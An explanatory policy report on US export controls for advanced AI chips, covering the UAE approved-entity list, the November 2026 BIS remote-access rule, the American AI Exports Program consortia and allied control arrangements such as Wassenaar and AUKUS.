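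CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced BIS, but a regulation is unlikely to contain such evidence. The hardest part to defend is the promise in the preamble to review applications involving MGX favourably, because BIS gave no reason for it and did not extend it to MGX's competitors. There could be an innocent commercial explanation, since MGX is a large investor in AI and has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. The promise also has limited legal effect, because BIS must still review each application. But BIS could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing a test that any investor could meet.

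Critics also object that the partnership moves AI infrastructure offshore. The National (2025) lists Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about the partnership in *The Washington Post*, among the commentators trying to slow it down. A 5-gigawatt campus would give the UAE a large share of the computing power on which American AI companies depend, and with it some bargaining power over Washington. The official answer is a promise of matching investment in the United States. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Khaleej Times that whatever the company built in the UAE it would "continue to match in the US", and G42 already has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York.

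Matching helps with jobs and investment, but less with the supply of chips. A new data centre in Texas needs chips too, and while they are scarce, every one that goes to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to an American customer. BIS wrote that the exemption would not compromise construction in the United States, but it did not ask for a certificate to that effect, although it does for chip sales to China. The July rule also does not make approval depend on matching investment. BIS mentioned the investment only in its press release, which reported that the UAE had reaffirmed the commitment. If the UAE fell behind on the investment, BIS could refuse to renew G42's approval in April, but the approvals held by the government and the eight American companies would continue unless BIS amended the list.

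Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the model if the United States offers similar treatment to other Gulf partners. Saudi Arabia had not received such treatment by December 2026. The Saudi company Humain, which won the same allowance as G42 on the same day in 2025, still needs a licence for each further purchase.

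## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The UAE's approved-entity list governs who may receive advanced chips. Renting is harder to control, because a company in Beijing can use a processor in Kuala Lumpur without taking delivery of it. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy. BIS closed most of this gap in the rule that also abolished the Data Center VEU and imposed a licence requirement on five more countries.

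### Renting what a company could not buy

In an early case described in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, through third parties. This rental business then grew quickly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the ten biggest importers of advanced AI chips, and attributes much of their demand to data centres serving China.

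Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* (2026) suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Outsiders could hardly check this because Malaysia did not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asked its cloud partners for some information about their customers and, under company policy rather than law, capped Chinese business at 49 per cent of their services.

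Renting was arguably better for the United States than smuggling. The chips stayed outside China, their operators could cut off a customer, and American companies could openly earn money from the sales. But a developer that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model when the contract ends, and a rented chip is nearly as useful as a purchased one for the military and intelligence work that the controls aim to prevent.

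### Guidance, a bill and a draft

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with the purchase of chips and confirmed the licence requirement for companies from D:5 countries and Macau. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had suspended only the Diffusion Rule's controls by destination, and only for transactions that did not involve such companies. Holland & Knight (2026) believes that GAO's decision earlier that month had made exporters less certain about this.

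Under the guidance, bona fide data centre operators acting consistently with the EAR also did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had, "until further notice from BIS". An operator with Chinese tenants could reasonably have taken this as permission to carry on.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would also cover chips inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes its aim as bringing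 some foreign access to "U.S.-hosted compute" under export controls.

Press reports in March 2026 described a draft regulation with licensing thresholds of 1,000 and 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to roughly 2,500 and 500,000 H100s. The rule BIS issued in November is based mainly on who uses the chips and which country they are going to, and does not include those thresholds.

### When a data centre's customers trigger a licence

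BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an *interim final rule*, which binds exporters while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS normally writes the EAR itself, but it announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

A new section of the EAR, 744.24, covers shipments of advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The limit applies only to the computing power those customers get, so a site with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them (7.9 million TPP) to a Chinese company is below it. Once a data centre goes over the limit, the requirement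 appears to cover every advanced chip sent there, including chips meant for other customers.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several connected buildings. Suppose a Japanese cloud company rents a Chinese developer 400 H100s in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka. At 15,800 TPP per chip, each site provides 6.32 million TPP, about half the limit. If the two are "linked data centers", they count together:

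800 × 15,800 = 12.64 million TPP

The supplier then needs a licence for the company's next order, even though shipping to Japan does not in itself require one. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Cloud companies commonly connect their sites this way, so the definition could cover an operator's whole regional network. The firm suggests these operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

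Unrelated Chinese customers probably also count together, since most summaries of the rule refer to "companies" in the plural. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be important subjects for public comment.

The limit is low by industry standards, at no more than about 300 GB300s, which are equivalent to 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that marked an advanced model under the Diffusion Rule. A Chinese developer could try to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, but training one large model across distant sites with slow connections is difficult. The work of running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites, so the rule is likely to be less effective against that use.

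The rule also applies to chips already in place. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt buys 2,000 H100s for German car makers without a licence, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The data centre must first get permission from BIS, even though no hardware will move. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty.

### What a supplier has to find out

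Under the rule, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and keep records of what it learns. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the lack of an answer less strongly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A cautious supplier would hold the shipment under either reading.

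Holland & Knight report that the limit also counts computing power rented to a company outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A server maker selling to a data centre in Madrid may therefore have to consider whether a Spanish software firm renting from the data centre has Chinese clients.

Some data centres will struggle to provide the required information. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators. Companies that provide only the building, power and cooling may know little about who ultimately uses the machines. Complying is easier for an American cloud company that runs its own servers and bills its own customers, because it already has much of the information.

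When a supplier needs a licence, BIS will review the application case by case. It allows no licence exceptions unless it provides otherwise. The case-by-case review formally makes renting advanced chips easier than buying them, because a Chinese company that wants to own them in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

### The recommender exemption and the February deadline

BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", software that selects which products or videos to show a user. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A company relying on the exemption must file an online report with BIS.

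The exemption lets Chinese shopping and video companies keep running ordinary services on chips abroad. It will be hard to police, because the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. An operator that rents out whole machines may not know which task a customer is running unless it monitors the work closely, which the customer may not allow.

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster quotes the penalty for missing this deadline as "future export restrictions". The phrase suggests that BIS is relying on operators' need for more chips, which gives it less influence over data centres that don't plan to expand.

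The rule requires operators to *obtain* a licence by February, not just apply for one, and an application filed in December could easily still be under review then. Comments offer little help with the deadline, since BIS will have only 29 days after they close to read them and change the rule. As of late November, BIS's web page for the rule, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, listed no amendment but included a warning that the filing instructions for exclusions might change.

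### Licences for five more countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. They need one even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries unacceptable, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

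The four South-East Asian countries were all large chip importers with Chinese demand nearby. The case for including Brazil is less obvious, and the law firms give no separate reason for it. BIS will review applications case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS each month. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. If a Malaysian cloud company and Microsoft each ordered 1,000 H100s for neighbouring buildings in Johor, the Malaysian company's order would need a licence, while Microsoft's supplier would normally only have to report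 the shipment. Microsoft's order would also need a licence if its data centre provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The distinction makes some sense because BIS can punish an American parent at home, but it is a poor guide to how well either company checks its customers. Even if a Malaysian operator has excellent security, BIS doesn't take that into account until it considers a licence application.

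### What is left of advance approval

The original VEU programme remains available, as the National Law Review confirms, but BIS no longer has a programme through which data centres in many countries can apply for approval. For AI chips, what remains is a set of lists and headquarters tests:

| Company | What removes the licence requirement | Can others qualify by applying? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator in the UAE | A place on the approved-entity list | Yes, by requesting an advisory opinion |
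| Data-centre operator in the five countries | An American headquarters or ultimate parent, plus monthly reports by the supplier | No |
| Data-centre operator in Saudi Arabia | No equivalent exemption | No |
| Designer whose chips a foundry makes | "Approved" or "authorized" status | Yes, for approved status |

The last row concerns a separate part of the rule. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre processors, and BIS has reduced the ways they can show otherwise. These companies now need a licence to transfer such chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. According to Holland & Knight, designers from Israel and other countries outside Taiwan and groups A:1 and A:5 cannot be "authorized". An Israeli chip designer can still seek approval under its own name, but a Singaporean data centre has no similar procedure.

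### The dispute over BIS's authority

A 2009 advisory opinion made it difficult for BIS to treat computing power as an export. In section 744.24, BIS largely avoided this problem by controlling the chips instead. Since a new use inside a foreign country counts as a transfer, BIS can argue that renting H100s to a Chinese company is a restricted use of the chips. This seems a sound basis for controlling future shipments. But it leaves a gap within the United States, because a chip shipped from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to cover that case.

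BIS's claims about what its earlier rule covered are harder to defend. The 2023 requirement that the May guidance confirmed covers chips "for an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau. Many companies took this to mean chips that such an entity bought or received. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS says that a shipment had always also been "for" a Chinese company if that company was to remotely use more than half of the data centre's computing power.

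This second test has no minimum size. Suppose a data centre in Thailand bought 500 H100s in 2024 and had agreed in advance to rent 300 of them to a Chinese company. The rental came to 4.7 million TPP, far below the new limit, but it took up 60 per cent of the site. On BIS's reading, the supplier should have had a licence. BIS has told companies in this position to report their own violation through a voluntary self-disclosure.

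The words "for an entity" give BIS some support because they are broader than "to an entity", and a company that builds a data centre for one Chinese tenant is in a sense buying the chips on the tenant's behalf. But the phrase does not mention remote users or a 50 per cent test. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that BIS is making the ban retroactive to 2023, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Many lawmakers evidently thought BIS needed new powers, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass its bill. The May 2026 guidance had also told bona fide operators to carry on.

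BIS would therefore have difficulty punishing a company for a rental that predates the preamble, because American courts generally expect an agency to give fair warning of what it forbids. Companies may disclose such rentals anyway, because a dispute with BIS is expensive even for a company that would win it, and BIS will also decide on the company's next licence application.

### Responses in South-East Asia

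In mid-November, Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer. On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026).

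Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more guarded on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies making chips there export them only to the United States, but not similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The law firms describe no such condition in the November rule, which mainly concerns chips going into data centres. Anwar may have been referring to wider trade talks.

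Malaysia had begun tightening its own controls before the rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. It now plans a law requiring data centres to disclose how many controlled chips they have. The digital ministry expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, probably too late to help operators meet the February deadline. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of the operators' customers in China.

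CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, which assumed that data centres were disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction was postponed. The effect would be small for an economy growing at about 5 per cent a year, but investors in individual companies faced greater risk. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week before BIS released the rule.

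The immediate cause of the rule was Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Singapore is investigating it over suspected false declarations about servers, and others have accused it of diverting chips to China. The case became a political scandal in early November, when reports linked Megaspeed's former chief executive to Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, who then resigned as head of Nvidia. The scandal added to the pressure in Washington for a tough rule, although the rule, at 132 pages, must have been largely complete by then.

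Singapore's government did not openly oppose the rule. The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* (2026) reports that two ministries were exploring with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". The ministries did not say what form that access might take, but a local operator would gain most from a way to prove its reliability once instead of for every order. Without one, Singapore will have what The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) calls a two-tier environment, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand more easily than their local competitors.

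Singapore also disputes that it has been a poor partner in enforcement. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said that her country started investigating Megaspeed on its own in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026), she said Singapore had asked the American server maker Supermicro for information, received very little, and told American officials about the difficulty. The disagreement could affect ordinary buyers, because BIS will consider a country's cooperation when it reviews their licence applications.

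## Company consortia in the American AI Exports Program

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 company consortia whose AI products American officials will recommend to foreign buyers. Commerce has approved the consortia as sellers without examining their customers, and they still need a licence for any shipment that would otherwise require one. On the same day, BIS released the remote-access rule, which extended the licence requirement to five more countries.

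### From the executive order to the call for proposals

President Trump created the programme through Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications. The aim was to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

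Trump gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme. The department announced its launch on 21 October, the ninetieth day, according to Abrams, in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. A week later, in the Federal Register (2025), the department was still asking the public how companies should form consortia, which foreign markets mattered and how officials should evaluate proposals. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout in March as delayed and sometimes confused.

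The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes American exports, accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. Commerce has since renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, in line with its new vocabulary.

### What a pre-set consortium must offer

A *pre-set consortium* is a standing team of companies that offers a complete AI package to foreign customers in general. It does not need to have found a buyer, but it must name at least one target country or region and describe the foreign competition there. Its package must cover five layers:

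1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare the data that models use.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Security for those models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, finance or government administration.

The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must belong to the consortium. One company can cover several layers or join several consortia. Commerce does not require a particular legal structure or a minimum number of members, so a single large company could apparently meet most of the requirements with its own products.

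Cloud services count towards the first layer, so a consortium can qualify without exporting any chips. Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on its own cloud, with AI agents that use Salesforce's models and those of other developers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A foreign ministry that buys this package is buying a service and may never receive any chips.

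Every consortium has an *anchor member*, which submits the proposal and deals with Commerce for the others. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign ultimate parent. It must also have experience selling abroad and the capacity to manage delivery in several countries.

### Foreign members and foreign parts

Companies from allied countries may join, but Commerce limits what they can supply. It presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Packages built around Nvidia processors from TSMC's Taiwanese factories could fall below this threshold, depending on how Commerce counts the other equipment. Commerce does not automatically disqualify a package that falls short.

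Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds an AI model's intellectual property. Commerce relaxes this condition for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for others to use. An American-controlled company can meet the condition by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting such a model. A consortium could therefore offer a French open-weight model in Brazil through an American partner.

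Another exception covers what Commerce calls National Champion Enterprises, which are foreign companies that supply the models or the largest share of the hardware in a package for their own country. The Secretary of Commerce must find that their participation serves the American national interest, and Commerce expects to approve them only in exceptional cases. A South Korean chip designer could be the main hardware supplier for a package sold in South Korea, but not for one sold in Japan.

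Companies from "countries of concern", which include China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners, and neither can companies under their majority control. Commerce also refuses open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Its policy on hardware components is less clear. It asks consortia to disclose any components from the barred companies, which suggests that it would not automatically reject a package containing, for example, a Chinese power supply.

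### Security, compliance and selection

A proposal must explain how the consortium will protect data and AI systems and which cybersecurity standards it will follow. Commerce compares these plans with frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, or with similar frameworks suited to the target market. Commerce does not prescribe guards, outside audits or limits on who may rent computing power, all of which BIS required of approved buyers under the AI Diffusion Rule.

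The consortium must also identify goods, destinations, uses and technical features that could trigger export controls, and describe its compliance programme. Commerce accepts preliminary information without the end users' names, because a pre-set consortium may not know them yet. This is sensible for a standing offer, but it leaves out the end users' identities, which matter most for assessing the risk of diversion.

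Proposals go first to the National AI Center, which the International Trade Administration opened in San Francisco in March 2026 as a single entry point for AI companies seeking export help (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The center, now called the National SI Center, coordinates the review. Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days.

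The Secretary of Commerce decides which consortia to designate after consulting the Departments of State, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the White House science office. These departments only advise, whereas each had a vote on the committee for validated end users. Commerce uses no scoring formula, sets no limit on the number of consortia, and says it will designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest. Companies can revise and resubmit rejected proposals.

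### Consortia formed for a single deal

An *on-demand consortium* forms for a specific export opportunity and needs to supply only the layers that the deal requires. For example, if a hospital network in Kenya already had a cloud provider, an on-demand consortium could offer it just models and medical software, without having to find partners for the other layers.

The International Trade Administration said in a March press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), that its call for proposals would include both pre-set and on-demand consortia. The April notice covered only pre-set consortia and left on-demand ones for later. Stan gives 30 November 2026 as the opening date for on-demand applications.

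Both types go through the same selection process and can receive the same kinds of support. But officials have more to examine in an on-demand application because it concerns a particular deal. Commerce asks these applicants for a business plan and credible signs that the buyer is interested. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) approve of these requirements in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*.

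### What designation gives, and what it leaves to BIS

Commerce calls its approval of a consortium's package *designation*. A designated package joins a menu that American officials present to foreign buyers. It may also receive one or more of four benefits, when officials consider this to be in the American interest:

- Introductions to foreign officials and, where appropriate, government support for particular bids.
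- Presentation at the programme's events and activities.
- Priority in dealings over export controls, including priority review of licence applications linked to the package.
- Priority referral to federal sources of finance and help in coordinating with other agencies.

A referral does not guarantee a loan, because each lender decides under its own legal powers and credit standards. One possible lender is the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods and started an initiative called ExportAI on 21 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

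Priority in licence review can move an application up the queue, but it does not change the test BIS applies or give BIS a deadline. It also loses value as more consortia receive it, and Commerce has not capped their number.

The International Trade Administration states that designation does not "guarantee the approval of an export license or other authorization". All resulting transactions must comply with the EAR, including end-user requirements and licence conditions. By contrast, a supplier to a validated end user could ship listed goods without applying for a licence.

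| | Data Center VEU, until November 2026 | Designated pre-set consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Approved party | The buyer | A group of sellers |
| Decision | Unanimous vote of four departments | Secretary of Commerce, after consultation |
| Information about customers | Current and potential customers of the data centre | None required |
| Licence for each sale | Not needed for approved goods | Needed wherever the EAR require one |
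| Supervision after approval | Regular reports and on-site reviews | None specified in the call for proposals |

### One package sold in Indonesia

Suppose an American cloud company anchors a consortium with a server maker, a model developer and two software firms. Commerce has designated their package for South-East Asia. A commercial officer at the US embassy in Jakarta presents it to an Indonesian telecoms company, which wants to own 2,000 H100s, run the consortium's cloud software on them and offer the consortium's models to local banks.

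Commerce selected the consortium and approved its package in general before the telecoms company became a potential buyer, so it learned nothing from that process about the company's owners, security or customers. Once the company shows interest, American officials can arrange meetings with Indonesian ministries and refer the project to the Export-Import Bank.

Export licensing begins when the server maker prepares to ship and applies to BIS for the licence now required for sales to Indonesia. The server maker must also check whether the data centre will exceed the remote-access rule's limit for customers from D:5 countries or Macau, about 760 of the 2,000 chips.

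BIS may move the consortium's license application ahead of others because of the designation, but it reviews the application as it would any other. If BIS denies the license, the consortium stays on the menu but cannot deliver the servers.

The models and cloud software should cause less trouble. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced the control on the weights of advanced models, and that control appears to have ended with the rule. Even if it still applies, the banks would use the models over a network without receiving the weights.

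The consortium could avoid the destination licence if the American cloud company owned the 2,000 chips in Jakarta and rented their computing power to the telecoms company, because the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States would normally apply. Any other American cloud company could do the same without being part of a designated consortium.

Ownership of the servers therefore affects licensing in Indonesia far more than designation does. The exemption also gives consortia a reason to sell computing as a service, which leaves the customer with less control over the equipment. Saudi Arabia has no equivalent exemption, so the supplier would need a licence under either arrangement.

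### From 78 applications to 33 designations

Commerce received 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Under the planned timetable, complete proposals filed on the last day were due an answer by about 19 September. Commerce announced its first designations eight weeks after that.

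The 33 designated packages are 42 per cent of the applications. Stan calls them the first group, so it is unclear how many of the other 45 applications Commerce has refused and how many it is still considering. Nineteen companies anchor the 33 consortia, so some lead more than one. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

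As of early December, only weeks after the announcement, no export contract is known to have resulted from a designation. The better test will be whether designated consortia win customers that their members could not have won separately, and whether BIS approves the sales that need a license.

Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration would give the title "national champions" to more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The benefits described in the report closely resemble those of the exports programme, so the title may be another name for the programme's designations or part of a related scheme. Either way, these companies are different from the foreign National Champion Enterprises in the April notice.

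### Accountability, security and competition with China

A buyer that assembles its own AI system has to negotiate with a server maker, a cloud company and a model developer, each of which may blame the others if the system fails. Packages can reduce this problem because every proposal must explain which companies will build, own, operate and support the system. The anchor member is the point of contact for the programme, but Commerce does not make it legally responsible to the buyer, so a buyer that wants one accountable supplier still has to secure that in its contract.

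Consortia could also improve security, because a group that designs the hardware, software and protections together should leave fewer gaps between them. But Commerce lets each consortium propose its own measures, so the level of protection may differ between packages. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest making government support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. These conditions would add little work for companies that already have good compliance programmes, and would give BIS better information when it receives a licence application.

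The government's main argument concerns China. In *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Commerce that promoting AI exports could help the United States cement its lead. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei has been expanding in Europe and Latin America. A government with few technical staff might well choose a complete Chinese system over a faster American chip that it would have to build a system around.

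Commerce considers a proposal stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern. Such a buyer may already use Huawei equipment or have Chinese partners, which would worry the officials reviewing the export licence. The customer that best justifies designating a consortium could therefore be one of the hardest to supply with chips.

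### Lock-in, small firms and partners' own technology

Changing suppliers is expensive once a ministry has moved its data to one company's cloud and trained its staff on that company's applications. Some advocates of AI exports see this as an advantage. Winter-Levy and Tawil want officials to favour uses "sticky enough" for switching costs to support a lasting American presence. A foreign government can also foresee those costs and decide not to buy.

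One proposal would increase competition between American suppliers. The Commerce Department and the US Trade and Development Agency, which helps prepare infrastructure projects abroad, would turn a partner's needs into a written specification, collect bids and let the partner choose. The present programme already offers some of this flexibility, since buyers can compare 33 packages and need not take every layer. This protects buyers from depending on one company, but it does little for a government worried about depending on the United States.

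Few small companies can supply all five layers or manage delivery in several countries, and Commerce does not reimburse the cost of a proposal. They can join a consortium or work as subcontractors, but they have to persuade a larger company to include them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the programme encourage a broad range of American AI companies to take part (CNAS 2025). On-demand consortia should help, because a small developer can join a bid for one application without finding a chip supplier.

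Large companies may receive help with sales they would have made anyway. CNAS argued for spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that this is difficult, because a deal that needs government support is more likely to lack a sustainable business case. They fault Commerce for leaving the choice of markets largely to the applicants while telling them little about what foreign governments want.

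Many of those governments want to develop their own AI industries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026). Yet a foreign developer whose models are not open-weight needs special approval to supply them, and can do so only for packages in its home country. The programme gives it little help in selling elsewhere.

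A partner can still buy American chips outside the programme and run its own models on them, although a company in a country such as Indonesia would have to wait for a licence first.

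## Arrangements among allied governments

BIS alone decides whether that Indonesian company gets its chips and how long it waits. A list of approved buyers would shorten the wait, but BIS would still write the list, and most of its powers apply only in the United States. Its officers cannot search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a broker in Singapore. Governments acting together could make diversion a crime in each of their countries, inspect data centres there, share the cost of very large computers and agree beforehand on how the rules may change. No agreement in force does all of this for AI chips, though a few do part of it, mostly for other goods.

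### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The arrangement replaced COCOM, the Western allies' Cold War export committee, in 1996. COCOM members could veto one another's sales of listed goods to the Soviet bloc, but Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales. Each writes the common list into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, the arrangement rests on informal understandings, not a treaty, and its members make every decision by consensus.

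Russia is a member, so it can block any new entry. WorldECR (2024) cites a report that counts 42 members and only one plenary meeting a year. The other members cannot realistically expel Russia, because Russia would have to vote for its own removal.

The Wassenaar list has no equivalent of entry 3A090, the American entry for advanced AI chips. An older entry for fast computers, which uses a different measure of speed, may cover some large AI systems. The membership is also poorly suited to controlling AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, is not a member, and neither are Singapore and Israel.

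European governments have started to work around Russia's veto. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed a commitment by ministers to write the blocked controls into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The Commission updated the EU's control list in September 2025. The additions include quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing circuits", according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The technical definitions determine whether those circuits include the same processors as 3A090.

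Whether the EU also controls a chip affects whether customs officers there can stop it. Suppose a dealer in Hamburg tries to send 100 H100s to Shenzhen. American law forbids the reexport without a licence, but German customs officers enforce EU and German law. They can stop the shipment at the port if the chips are on the EU control list. Otherwise, they may have no grounds to hold it unless they suspect a military use, and BIS has to pursue the dealer later from abroad.

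Europe was slow to act partly because its export laws had a narrower purpose. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022) explained that EU members had traditionally controlled goods to limit the spread of weapons, and would have to change their laws significantly to match the newer American controls. The United States already had considerably more legal authority. SWP, a Berlin research institute, wrote in 2023 that the member states would first have to agree on how closely to follow Washington.

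### An exception for countries with equivalent controls

On 6 September 2024, BIS acted outside Wassenaar by introducing worldwide licence requirements for certain quantum computers, chipmaking machines, 3D-printing equipment and technology for the newest type of transistor. It also created a licence exception for countries that adopt equivalent controls. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this a "plurilateral" regime, one that willing states can run without waiting for the rest.

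To qualify, a government puts the same item on its own control list. If BIS considers the controls equivalent, it adds the country to a published chart. Exporters can then send the item there without a licence, and companies can move it within and among the eligible countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor*. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven like-minded countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia.

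The exception depends on a country's laws, so a small laboratory in Kyoto gets the same treatment as a large company, and neither has to apply for approved status. But Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* does not list AI chips among the eligible goods.

BIS could extend its licence exception for countries with equivalent export controls to cover AI chips. Close allies would gain little, because their ordinary purchases already need no licence. Malaysia would gain a great deal. It requires permits to export American AI chips and plans a disclosure law for data centres, and under the exception these measures could allow every reliable Malaysian buyer to get chips without a licence. Under the November rule, BIS only considers these measures when it reviews each application.

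The method's weakness is that two countries can enforce the same law very differently. BIS would have to judge how well Malaysian inspectors work, and it could remove Malaysia from the chart if its assessment changed. Governments that qualify for the exception have no say in that decision.

### Authorised users under AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to share other military technology. Since 1 September 2024, an exemption in the State Department's arms-export regulations has let approved organisations in the three countries trade many defence goods, services and technical data without a licence for each transaction. The approved organisations in Australia and the United Kingdom are called *authorised users*.

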